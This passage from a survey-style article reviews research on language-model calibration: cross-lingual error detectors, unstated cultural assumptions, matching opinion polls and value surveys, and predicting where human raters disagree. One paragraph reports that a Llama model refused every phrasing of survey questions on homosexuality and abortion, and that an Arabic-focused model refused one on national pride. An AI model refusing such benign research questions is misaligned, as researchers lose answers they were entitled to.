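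The researchers suggest that training dominated by English adapts the last layers to English output and distorts confidence in other languages. The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it, since they did not retrain a model on a different mix of languages. Averaging the probabilities from the better layers improved calibration without further training. The method requires access to the model's internal states, as well as labelled questions for selecting the layers. It changes only the model's confidence, so it cannot supply a local fact the model lacks.

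### Error detectors in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested whether signals still rank answers well outside English, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages, such as the capital of Irion County in Texas, from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and added translated exam questions. The facts tested therefore stay the same across languages.

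On the questions about capitals, average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. The AUROC of a classifier trained on the model's internal activations fell much less, from 0.79 in English to about 0.74 in Bengali and 0.70 in Urdu. Based on the reported ratios, the AUROC of semantic entropy changed by about 10 points in Bengali and 12 in Urdu. The classifiers did better than the sampling methods in every language.

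Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors are fairly robust to a change of language. Their comparison of accuracy with AUROC exaggerates the difference, because accuracy can fall to zero while an uninformative detector still has an AUROC of 0.5. In Urdu, the classifier lost nearly a third of the advantage over chance that it had in English (9 of 29 points). The automatic grading was also less accurate outside English, which probably lowered the measured AUROC somewhat. It agreed with people in at least 88% of cases, compared with more than 95% in English.

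The classifiers needed labelled answers in the language they would be used for. When a version based on the model's attention scores was trained only on English, its average AUROC on capitals fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu, almost no better than chance. Training it on all five languages raised the scores to 0.71 in Bengali and 0.67 in Urdu. Semantic entropy doesn't require labelled answers, but it needs a reliable way to group answers by meaning in each language.

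### Questions that leave out the country

All these tests rely on questions that make clear which place they concern, but people often leave this out. "Which side of the road do people drive on?" has a different answer in Kenya than in the United States, so a model's answer of "the right" depends on an unstated assumption about the country.

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, propose checking for such assumptions by measuring entropy with and without the country. About two thirds of countries drive on the right, so a model that reflected this would have an entropy of 0.64 nats on the general question. Naming Kenya should bring the entropy close to zero. The measure is the average drop over n countries:

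Δ = (1/n) Σ [H(no country named) − H(country i named)]

A positive Δ means that naming the country made the model more certain, as it should. Suppose a model assumes an American setting and gives "right" a probability of 0.95 on the general question, for an entropy of 0.20 nats. If naming Kenya changes the probabilities to 0.6 for "left" and 0.4 for "right", the entropy rises to 0.67 nats and Δ is −0.47. The model then appears more certain on the general question, even though that question gives it less information.

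Saha and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions about everyday life in China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States.

| Country named | Average drop in entropy | Questions where entropy fell | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.094 | 48% | 36% |
| China | −0.023 | 40% | 44% |
| India | −0.049 | 48% | 44% |
| Kenya | −0.114 | 40% | 48% |
| Iran | −0.293 | 24% | 44% |

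For each of the five countries, naming the country made the model more certain on fewer than half the questions. Average entropy rose most for Iran and fell only for the United States. This would be expected if the model already assumed something like an American setting, but its accuracy was lowest on the United States questions, which fits that explanation less well. With 25 questions per country, only the change for Iran is clearly different from zero. Saha and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, and it relies on the first token of the reply containing the answer.

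The test still shows a weakness in every signal computed from a single wording of a question. As with other ambiguous questions, a model that always makes the same assumption can look certain, so none of these signals would warn a user in Kenya. Rewording the question to name the user's country could reveal the problem, because the answer or its entropy would change.

Models seldom state such assumptions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked a detail needed to answer them. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context, and 52% of the 471 were wrong. The models hedged in 27% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

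## Comparisons with opinion polls and value surveys

A question that names a country can still lack a single right answer, because people in that country disagree. Researchers then use survey results as the standard and run two tests. One checks whether a model is more uncertain on the questions that divide people, which is called uncertainty alignment. The other checks whether the model's response distribution matches the population's. A model can pass one test and fail the other. If 80% of people favour a policy and a model gives "in favour" a probability of 20%, its entropy equals the population's (0.50 nats), but its distribution has the majority opposing the policy.

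### Are models uncertain where people are divided?

In *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) began with 38 questions from American polls the Pew Research Center ran in 2022 and 2023. They left out questions about personal experience and about topics on which opinion changes quickly. Each question had at least 5,079 respondents, and the entropy of their answers measured how divided they were. The researchers then prompted Llama and Mistral models to pick the lettered option they most agreed with.

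The researchers compared eight measures of the models' uncertainty. Some used only part of the next-token probabilities. Choice entropy is calculated from the option letters alone, top-k entropy from the k most likely tokens (ten in this study), and nucleus size is the number of tokens needed to reach 95% of the probability. Other measures included the model's own rating of its answer and the disagreement among 30 variants of the model, each with random parts of the network switched off.

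Top-k entropy tracked human disagreement most closely, although it did worse in the larger models. A regression that combined several measures reached a correlation of about 0.5 on questions not used to fit it. This figure is rough, because a correlation of 0.5 over 38 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7. The researchers counted any correlation of at least 0.3 as significant, but with 38 questions, 0.3 narrowly misses the usual 5% level.

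A much larger study, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025), tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,998 questions drawn at random from a polling archive. Nine uncertainty measures, including choice entropy and top-k entropy, had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human disagreement in every model. But the models' top answer matched the public's only 27% to 43% of the time, compared with about 26.5% for guessing, and their ranking of the remaining options was close to random.

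The correlation between model entropy and human disagreement may partly be an artifact of the number of answer options, which averaged 3.77 but varied between questions. Maximum entropy rises with the number of options, so human and model answers both tend to have higher entropy on questions with more options. Even a model that gave every option the same probability would show a positive correlation with human disagreement. The study does not seem to have rescaled its entropies to correct for this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

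Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, did rescale the human entropies and found a much weaker relationship on questions of preference. They tested 30 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using the base and post-trained version of each, on four datasets. They used MMLU, which has no record of human disagreement, only to measure calibration. The other three had 504 reading-comprehension questions, 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered, and 8,724 preference questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud*, with about 89 respondents each.

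On the preference questions, the correlation was consistently significant but very weak. With 8,724 questions, even a correlation of about 0.02 is significant at the 5% level. The type of question may also have contributed to the drop from 0.5. One item asks people to name something that might protect them from the sun at the beach. The answers depend on what comes to mind first, and people who say "umbrella" do not disagree with those who say "sunscreen".

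The general-knowledge questions produced the clearest correlations. On these questions, post-trained models matched human uncertainty less well than their base models on nearly every measure. The models' internal activations also predicted human uncertainty better than their outputs did. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, a linear model trained on the activations reached a correlation of about 0.6 with human entropy, compared with 0.32 for the best output measure. This comparison somewhat favours the activations, because the researchers fitted only the linear model to human data.

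It is unclear whether either finding holds for opinions. People split on a general-knowledge question mainly because some do not know the answer, so a model may be uncertain about the same questions because the same facts are hard for it. The result also depended on the format. When the models wrote their answers to these questions instead of choosing a letter, almost none of the measures correlated with human uncertainty, which the researchers estimated from response times for this format.

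### How far apart are two response distributions?

The second test needs a measure of distance. A common one is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

distance = √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Tomov and colleagues used for questions with several valid answers. Suppose 80% of people favour a policy and 20% oppose it, and model A has the shares reversed. The average is then 50/50, each divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193, and the distance is √0.193, or 0.44. Model B gives "in favour" a probability of 95%. The average is 87.5/12.5, the divergences are 0.022 and 0.032, and the distance is 0.17. With natural logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions with no answer in common. Some papers leave out the square root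 and report the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| | In favour/against | Entropy | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80/20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model A | 20/80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Model B | 95/5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Model A does better on uncertainty alignment and model B does better on matching the distribution.

Two other distances are common in this field. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distributions equal, which is 0.60 for model A and 0.15 for model B. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far that probability has to move. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance because many surveys have ordered scales. On a four-point scale, moving 20% of the answers from "strongly agree" to "agree" gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 steps, and moving them to "strongly disagree" gives 0.6. Total variation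 is 0.2 in both cases.

### Answers more concentrated than people's

Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for this research. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al.) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions with those of American demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al.) compared model answers with those of people in many countries, using questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and other values.

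*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) summarizes the main results. The models in the American study disproportionately reflected the views of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. In the global study, gaps remained even when the prompt named the country the model should represent, and models put most of their probability on a few answers where people's answers were spread out.

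Newer models' answers still vary much less than people's. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, found this when they tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, on World Values Survey questions from ten countries.

Raising the temperature adds variety but also moves the average. Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and gives 4 a probability of 90% and each other number 2.5%, for an average of 3.875. At a temperature of 2, the probability of 4 falls to 60% and each of the others rises to 10%. The average drops to 3.5, although nothing suggests that people hold a lower opinion. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

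qᵣ ∝ pᵣ^(1/T) × exp(βr)

where pᵣ is the original probability of answer r, T is the temperature, and β is the value that restores the original average. In the example, the probabilities of 1 to 5 become about 4%, 5%, 8%, 67% and 16%. The average is 3.875 again, but the answers are more varied than at first. With T fitted on other survey questions, this correction brought the variety of the models' answers much closer to that of people's.

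The averages themselves improved when the researchers replaced the country's name with personas, which were short descriptions based on individual respondents' answers to a few core value questions. They ran the model once per persona and averaged the results. The gains were largest for countries that the models had represented poorly, such as Ghana. Both methods need survey data, and the persona method needs it from the country itself, so they are better suited to extending a survey to new questions than to replacing one.

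Drawing more samples from a model does not remove the difference between its answer distribution and the human one. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human respondents to security surveys and found that repeated runs of one model produced almost identical distributions, which still differed from the human one.

A model can also match a survey on every question separately and still misrepresent how opinions go together. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared two ways of making a small model answer for ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives: describing the group in the prompt, and using a version of the model trained on the group's Reddit posts. The trained versions came closer to the survey on single questions for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then calculated which answers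 rose and fell together across the groups, and correlated this pattern with the survey's. The correlation was 0.16 for prompting and 0.09 for training, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real respondents.

Prompting often reduced a group to one stereotyped answer, while training often overstated how much the group's members disagreed. A model that gives more varied answers therefore does not necessarily represent people more accurately.

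### Choosing an answer or describing the population

A model can answer a survey question as a respondent would, or it can describe how a population would respond. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how much this choice matters by testing five models on American political questions, international questions and a new survey about which books people would like to read. The table gives the range of total variation distances from the human answers, where lower is better.

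| Method | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Model states the percentages | 0.23–0.29 |
| Model writes out 30 simulated answers | 0.28–0.33 |
| Token probabilities of the option letters | 0.46–0.55 |
| Same probability for every option | 0.36 |

Token probabilities, the standard method in earlier work, did worse than giving every option the same probability. Much of GPT-4's error came from concentrating too much probability on a few options, since adjusting the temperature cut its distance from 0.55 to 0.27. The same adjustment barely helped a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, whose distance fell from 0.50 to 0.47.

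Missing knowledge cannot fully explain the poor token probabilities. In a simpler test, the model was given the exact chance that a biased coin would land on heads and asked to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for heads and tails were still far from the given chance, while the percentages it stated and the sequences of 30 flips it generated were much closer. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared stated distributions with repeated individual answers on nine tasks from behavioural science. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution, but models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better with individual answers.

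The percentages that models state can also be inaccurate. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three opinion surveys. They rescaled entropy so that 0 means one option has all the probability and 1 means every option has an equal share. The average was 0.75 for people's answers, 0.32 for the models' token probabilities and 0.85 for their stated percentages. The models' own answers were therefore more concentrated than people's, while their descriptions of the population were slightly too even.

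The two methods also often produce different top answers. For 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. Liu and colleagues describe this as a conflict between what a model knows and how it behaves. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference between the methods. The token probabilities came from a prompt for one answer from "a typical respondent" of the country. If 60% of that country holds a view, a typical respondent plausibly holds it too, so a model that always gave the majority view would be following the instruction. That would explain why token probability is concentrated on one answer, but not why the two methods have different top answers.

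An even distribution can also score well by accident. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to an OLMo model's stated percentages, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so any nearly even guess comes close. When Liu and colleagues mixed the stated percentages with the token probabilities, Mongolia fell to tenth place. However, they chose the mixture to keep the model's most likely answer, not to describe opinion better. In their main tests, it raised the average distance from people's answers from 0.29 to 0.34. A simpler safeguard is to report how well equal probabilities would have scored.

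### Do models exaggerate consensus?

Comparing whole distributions does not show whether a group shares a common set of beliefs. The 2023 global study noted that it was "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinion". In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) address this problem with cultural consensus theory, a method anthropologists developed to estimate a group's shared answers when no answer key exists.

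The method starts by correlating every pair of respondents across all the questions. If the group shares one set of beliefs, a single pattern will explain most of the agreement among its members. The strength of the consensus is

λ₁ / Σλ

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations and λ₁ is the largest. With three respondents and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the eigenvalues are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the strength is 2/3, or 0.67. Perfect agreement would give 1. Respondents who fit the main pattern closely get a higher "competence" score, and the consensus answer to each question is an average weighted by these scores. Competence here means agreement with the group and does not imply that the answers are correct.

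Pothugunta and Lalor applied this to ten countries and 12 topics from the World Values Survey. Ten models answered each question under six prompts, which gave 60 artificial respondents per country. The table covers five topics. "Match" is the share of questions on which models and people had the same consensus answer, and "difference" is the strength of the models' consensus minus the strength of people's.

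| Topic | Match, ethnically diverse countries | Difference | Match, less diverse countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.80 | +0.23 | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| Religious values | 1.00 | +0.17 | 0.80 | +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 | +0.20 | 0.48 | +0.15 |
| Ethical values | 0.34 | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.36 | −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same consensus answers as people but agreed with one another more strongly than people did. On science and technology, they also agreed more strongly, but often on answers that differed from people's consensus. On ethics and happiness, their consensus was weaker than people's. Across all 12 topics and both groups of countries, the models' consensus was stronger than people's in 18 of 24 cases, which mostly supports the usual finding that models understate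 disagreement.

These results describe a group of models, and a single model's answers may be far more uniform. Six sets of answers from the same model are also likely to resemble one another, which would raise the measured consensus. Weak consensus is not evidence of human-like variety either, because it may only mean that different models give different answers.

### Cultural position or measurement noise?

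Researchers often summarise a model's answers as a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries along two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad tested whether such positions are precise enough to interpret. They put the map's ten survey questions to 12 models and compared two kinds of noise with the differences between models:

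noise-to-signal ratio = (s + w) / b

For one model and one question, s is the standard deviation of the answers over ten runs with different random seeds, and w is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. The signal, b, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%) and reached 5.56 in the worst case. Larger models were not always steadier, as GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o mini's on two. A change in tone alone moved one Mistral model 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved one Qwen model only 0.1.

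The threshold of 1 is strict because the researchers add the two kinds of noise. If s is 0.5, w is 0.7 and b is 1, the ratio is 1.2. The usual formula for independent errors, √(s² + w²), would give 0.86, which is below the threshold. The signal is the spread between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, even a little noise would produce a high ratio, even if that answer was clearly closer to Sweden's than to Ghana's. A high ratio therefore means a model's answer is hard to distinguish from other models' answers. The effect of tone is more direct evidence that a model's exact position on the map is unreliable.

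The general direction of the bias was more stable. All ten models that could be placed on the map fell in the half that emphasises self-expression, including models from Chinese developers. The other two could not be placed because a Llama model refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 sets of instructions, and a model built for Arabic speakers refused to answer about national pride. Leaving these cases out removes some of the questions on which cultures differ most.

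Other choices in the procedure also affect the results. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of reading a model's answers to 206 World Values Survey questions: the probability of the option letter, the probability of the whole option text, and repeated written answers. Changing the prompt's style or the order or labels of the options altered the answers under all three methods, although larger models' answers changed less. Answers read from the probability of the whole option text changed least.

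Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model's survey answers predict its behaviour. In one scenario, a person's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home. The model rated how much it favoured agreeing and how much it favoured finding a care home, and the researchers correlated these ratings with its survey answer on the importance of family. Across many such scenarios, most correlations were only 0.1 to 0.3. These weak correlations may be partly due to the test, since GPT-4 wrote the scenarios and judged which actions reflected which values. Still, a model whose survey answers match a country's may give advice that people there would not recognise as reflecting their values.

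### What should calibration mean for opinions?

All these studies measure how far a model's answers are from those of some population, but they do not settle whether a model should reduce that distance. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) takes no position on whether closer agreement with a population is good. At least four aims are possible, and they would lead to different answers to a question such as "Should voting be compulsory?"

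One aim is for a model's answers to match the spread of views in a whole population. If 60% of a country favours compulsory voting, the model would argue for it in 60% of conversations and against it in the rest. This gives calibration a measurable target, and minority views would appear as often as people hold them, whereas a model that always gave the majority view would leave them out. Matching the population is the right standard for simulating a survey, but it is odd for giving advice, because each user would get one side, chosen at random, and would not see the overall balance. The model would also repeat common prejudices and errors in proportion to their popularity. Choosing the population is difficult too, since a model used in many countries could match the world, the user's country or the people who use the model, and these would often differ.

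Matching the views of a named community avoids part of that problem, because the user or developer specifies whose views count. This is useful for someone who wants to know how farmers or young people in Ghana might react to a proposal, and it could correct the bias towards Western values. But members of a community also disagree with each other, and models tend to stereotype them, as Williams and colleagues found with prompts that described a group. Matching is even harder to justify when a system guesses the community from a user's name or language. Someone asking for advice may not share their group's majority view, or may be asking because they doubt it. Similar problems arise when researchers compare models with ratings of emotion from different cultures.

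A third possibility is to present the range of reasonable views with the main arguments for each. Every user would then see the disagreement, and the model would not have to take a side. A well-argued position would be included even if few people held it. However, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and surveys cannot determine this because a popular view may rest on a factual error. Giving each view similar space may also suggest an even split where there is none. This aim also provides no numerical target for calibration. A researcher could check whether an answer leaves out an important view, but not whether a probability of 60% was correct.

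Finally, a model's estimates of public opinion could be calibrated. It might estimate that about 60% of a country favours compulsory voting, with a probable range of 50% to 70%. Researchers can check these estimates against surveys, so the ordinary definition of calibration applies again, and 90% of the model's 90% ranges should contain the true figure. Of the four aims, this is the only one for which expected calibration error and similar measures keep their usual meaning.

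In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) show how to produce such ranges from simulated answers. Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement, but 60% of a model's simulated respondents do. With ten simulated answers, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 90% and include the true 40%. With 1,000 answers, it would run from 57% to 63% and miss it. Extra samples reduce random error but not the model's bias, so the interval narrows around the wrong figure.

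Huang and colleagues therefore choose the number of simulated answers by testing the method on similar questions for which they have human data. They widen the intervals by a fixed factor, then take the largest number of answers for which the intervals rarely miss the human average at that number or any smaller one. For yes-or-no questions, this number can be read as the number of real respondents who would provide about as much information as the model. The guarantee that the intervals rarely miss applies to the average over similar questions, so they could still fail on a particular question or on a topic unlike those used for testing.

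Accurate claims about opinion depend on surveys, which become outdated and do not exist for many communities and questions. They also do not answer the user's question, because the share of people who support compulsory voting does not settle whether it is a good idea. An assistant could combine this aim with the third by setting out the main views and stating, with suitable uncertainty, how common each one is.

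The aim also changes how to read an uncertainty signal. If a model is supposed to match a divided population, its answers should differ from run to run, and low entropy is an error. If it is supposed to describe the range of views or estimate how many people hold each one, a well-informed model should give nearly the same answer every time. Disagreement among its answers could then indicate missing knowledge, as it does on questions with one right answer.

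## Judgement tasks on which human raters disagree

In labelling tasks, people categorise someone else's words or actions, whereas in opinion polls they give their own views. Raters might decide whether a message is hateful, whether one sentence implies another, or whether an act was wrong. Researchers usually collect labels from several raters and treat the majority label as correct. They can then compute expected calibration error (ECE), but the result can be misleading when raters disagree.

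### Why a model that matches the raters can look miscalibrated

Suppose raters split 60/40 on every message in a collection, and a model gives exactly those probabilities each time. Its top label always matches the majority label, so its measured accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is always 60%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40, even though its probabilities match the raters' split. A second model that always gave the majority label a probability of 100% would have an ECE of zero, but its probabilities would show none of the raters' disagreement.

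*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument and tests it on natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. It uses ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item and includes only items on which at most three of five earlier raters had agreed. When the researchers treated the raters' own distribution as a model's output, its expected calibration error was 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, scored 0.14 and so appeared better calibrated than a perfect copy of the raters.

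The majority label causes more of the problem than ECE itself. Comparing each answer in the 60/40 example with the label of one randomly chosen rater gives an accuracy of 60% and an ECE of zero. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that one rater's label per item also worked as well as the full distribution of labels for fitting a temperature to correct a model's confidence. Fitting the temperature to majority labels made models understate the raters' uncertainty. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found that adjusting a trained model's probabilities recovered most of the raters' distribution of cyberbullying labels.

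Even when computed from single raters' labels, ECE compares only averages. If raters split 50/50 on half the items and 70/30 on the rest, a model that always assigns the majority label a probability of 60% has an ECE of zero, although that probability differs from the raters' split by ten points on every item.

ECE can rank a model above people even when the model's answers are further from human answers. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used a dataset in which about 40 people had suggested the next word for each of 2,687 unfinished passages. Half of the people's answers, treated as a model, had an ECE of 0.57 against the most common human word. ChatGPT, asked to list 40 possible words, had an ECE of 0.08. But its list had a total variation distance of 0.82 from people's answers, compared with 0.42 between the two halves of the human group.

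### Measuring calibration on single items

Baan and colleagues propose comparing, for each item, the probability the model gives each label with the share of raters who chose it. Their first measure is the model's entropy minus the raters' entropy. The second is the share of items on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the raters do. The third and strictest is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

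As with survey answers, a model can match the raters' entropy without matching their distribution. Ranking the labels correctly does not guarantee the right entropy either. If raters choose three labels in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, a model that assigns them 80%, 15% and 5% ranks them correctly, but its entropy is 0.29 nats too low.

These measures also show that a model's ECE can fall sharply while its predictions move only slightly closer to the raters' judgements. Raising RoBERTa's temperature to 2 cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the raters fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The higher temperature removed some of the largest errors, but it also reduced the number of items on which the model matched the raters almost exactly.

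Item-level measures need many raters, though Baan and colleagues set no minimum. They compared RoBERTa with all 100 votes per item, and used random samples of 20 votes to show how close a very good model could realistically come. If the true split is 60/40, the split among five raters will differ from it by 17 percentage points on average, compared with nine points for 20 raters and four for 100. A perfect model tested against five raters would therefore have an average measured distance of about 0.17 on such items. Averaging over more items does not remove this error, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out. Small panels can also hide disagreement entirely, since three raters drawn from a population that splits 60/40 will all agree 28% of the time.

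### Predicting where raters will disagree

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict how raters will split when detecting hate speech, classifying emotion in online comments, and judging which chatbot responses are more helpful. The researchers compared preference-trained models that answered directly, the same models prompted to reason step by step, and models trained to reason at length with rewards for answers that software can check. The 60 setups covered five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with and without worked examples. In each setup, the model either stated the share of raters who would choose a label or gave ten sampled labels.

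The table covers items on which at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority. It gives the average gap (lower is better) between the predicted and actual shares when models stated the share without seeing worked examples.

| Task | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Reward-trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
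| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that reward-trained reasoning makes models worse at predicting disagreement, while step-by-step prompting helps preference-trained models. On these contested items, reward-trained models did better than preference-trained ones in only 18% of comparisons, and step-by-step prompting did better than direct answering in 70%. The harm is less clear when reward-trained models are compared with direct answering. The table shows that they did better on four of the five datasets, but worse on four of the five with worked examples. The harm is also less clear on a random sample of items, which included many on which raters agreed. There, reward-trained models came closer to the raters' shares in 62% of comparisons.

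To find a cause, the researchers read the reasoning of two DeepSeek models on 40 items where the models' predictions differed. In 85% of cases, the reward-trained model's reasoning focused on the labelling guidelines, as if all raters would apply them the same way, while the preference-trained model's reasoning considered raters' different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer could cause this focus on the guidelines. However, the four smaller reasoning models were trained on text written by the largest one, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the rewards.

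None of the averages in the table is good. Because the minority share on these items was between a third and a half, predicting 50% every time would have given a gap of at most 0.17. The models were given no indication that the items had been selected for disagreement, but their predictions still leaned too far towards one label or favoured the less popular one.

On contested items, asking a model for the share of raters who would choose each label worked better than sampling labels from it in 98% of comparisons, which agrees with what Meister and colleagues found for opinion surveys. Sampling predicted the majority label better. These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence on questions with one right answer. Ni and colleagues point out that a model that is 100% confident in the majority label when raters split 60/40 has no calibration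 error by the usual measure, even though it predicts no disagreement.

A model's uncertainty is also a weak guide to where raters disagree. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, with 28 possible emotion labels. The rank correlation between the entropy of a model's answers and the entropy of the raters' labels was only 0.20 to 0.24. Only three to five people had labelled each comment, so the human entropies were rough, which would have lowered any correlation. Still, a small model trained on labels from the same collection reached 0.47. Unless that model had seen some of the test comments in training, the comments contain more information about disagreement than the larger models' entropy reflects.

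### When confidence filters distort research findings

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts and then analyse the labels statistically. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) show in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* that keeping only the labels with high stated confidence, which seems a sensible way to reduce errors, can make the results worse.

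In one example, researchers used about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. A sentence is hawkish if it favours tighter monetary policy and dovish if it favours looser policy. For each day, they subtracted the number of dovish sentences from the number of hawkish ones and divided by the total. They then estimated how this score changed with consumer prices. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with labels from GPT-5-nano. Keeping only sentences with a stated confidence above 90 reduced the slope to 0.0261, less than a third of the human figure.

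Random labelling errors can produce this kind of shrinkage. If a share e of hawkish and dovish labels is swapped at random, the daily score is multiplied on average by 1 − 2e, and so is the slope. An error rate of 22% would be enough to explain the slope from the unfiltered labels. A useful confidence filter should have removed some of these errors and moved the slope back towards the human figure.

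Wang and colleagues attribute the further fall to miscalibration. But filtering also changes which sentences remain, and those that are easiest to label may have a weaker relationship with inflation. The human estimate used all the sentences, so comparing it with the filtered estimate cannot separate the two effects. Either way, a researcher who relied on the filter would have badly underestimated the relationship.

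The same study measured calibration for eight models and 14 concepts, including politeness, formality and hate speech. A model's score counted as correct if it fell within a set margin of the human score, such as ten points on a 100-point scale. The average ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Platt scaling, a standard correction, lowered ECE to 0.04 or less, but largely by moving every confidence towards the average accuracy. Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling because it preserves differences in confidence between answers. However, Brier scores after temperature scaling were mostly about 0.25, which a model would also get by stating 50% confidence every time.

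Some newer models do much better. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 19 language models on tasks such as detecting misinformation, persuasion and political ideology. Median ECE over the 15 main tasks ranged from 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks required choosing a category rather than a score.

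Even when median calibration is good, calibration can fail seriously on one concept. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of labels. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, it gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 but labelled only 38% of those correctly. On Indian English dialect, where they had expected poor calibration, its ECE was only 0.063. They therefore recommend checking confidence against a small set of human labels for every concept before using it as a filter.

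Both studies compare models with a single human label or score per item, so the objection from Baan and colleagues applies to them, but it doesn't justify the models' overconfidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence and matches the majority on 80% of items with two possible labels, and 75% of raters choose the majority label on every item. The model would match a randomly chosen rater only 65% of the time, so its overconfidence would grow from 10 percentage points to 25. Even when a model is well calibrated against the majority, its confidence may not show where raters disagree. On the one task with individual raters' scores, Ibrahim and Zaki found a correlation of at most 0.14 in absolute value between stated confidence and rater disagreement for the six models they checked.

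### Uncertainty on moral scenarios

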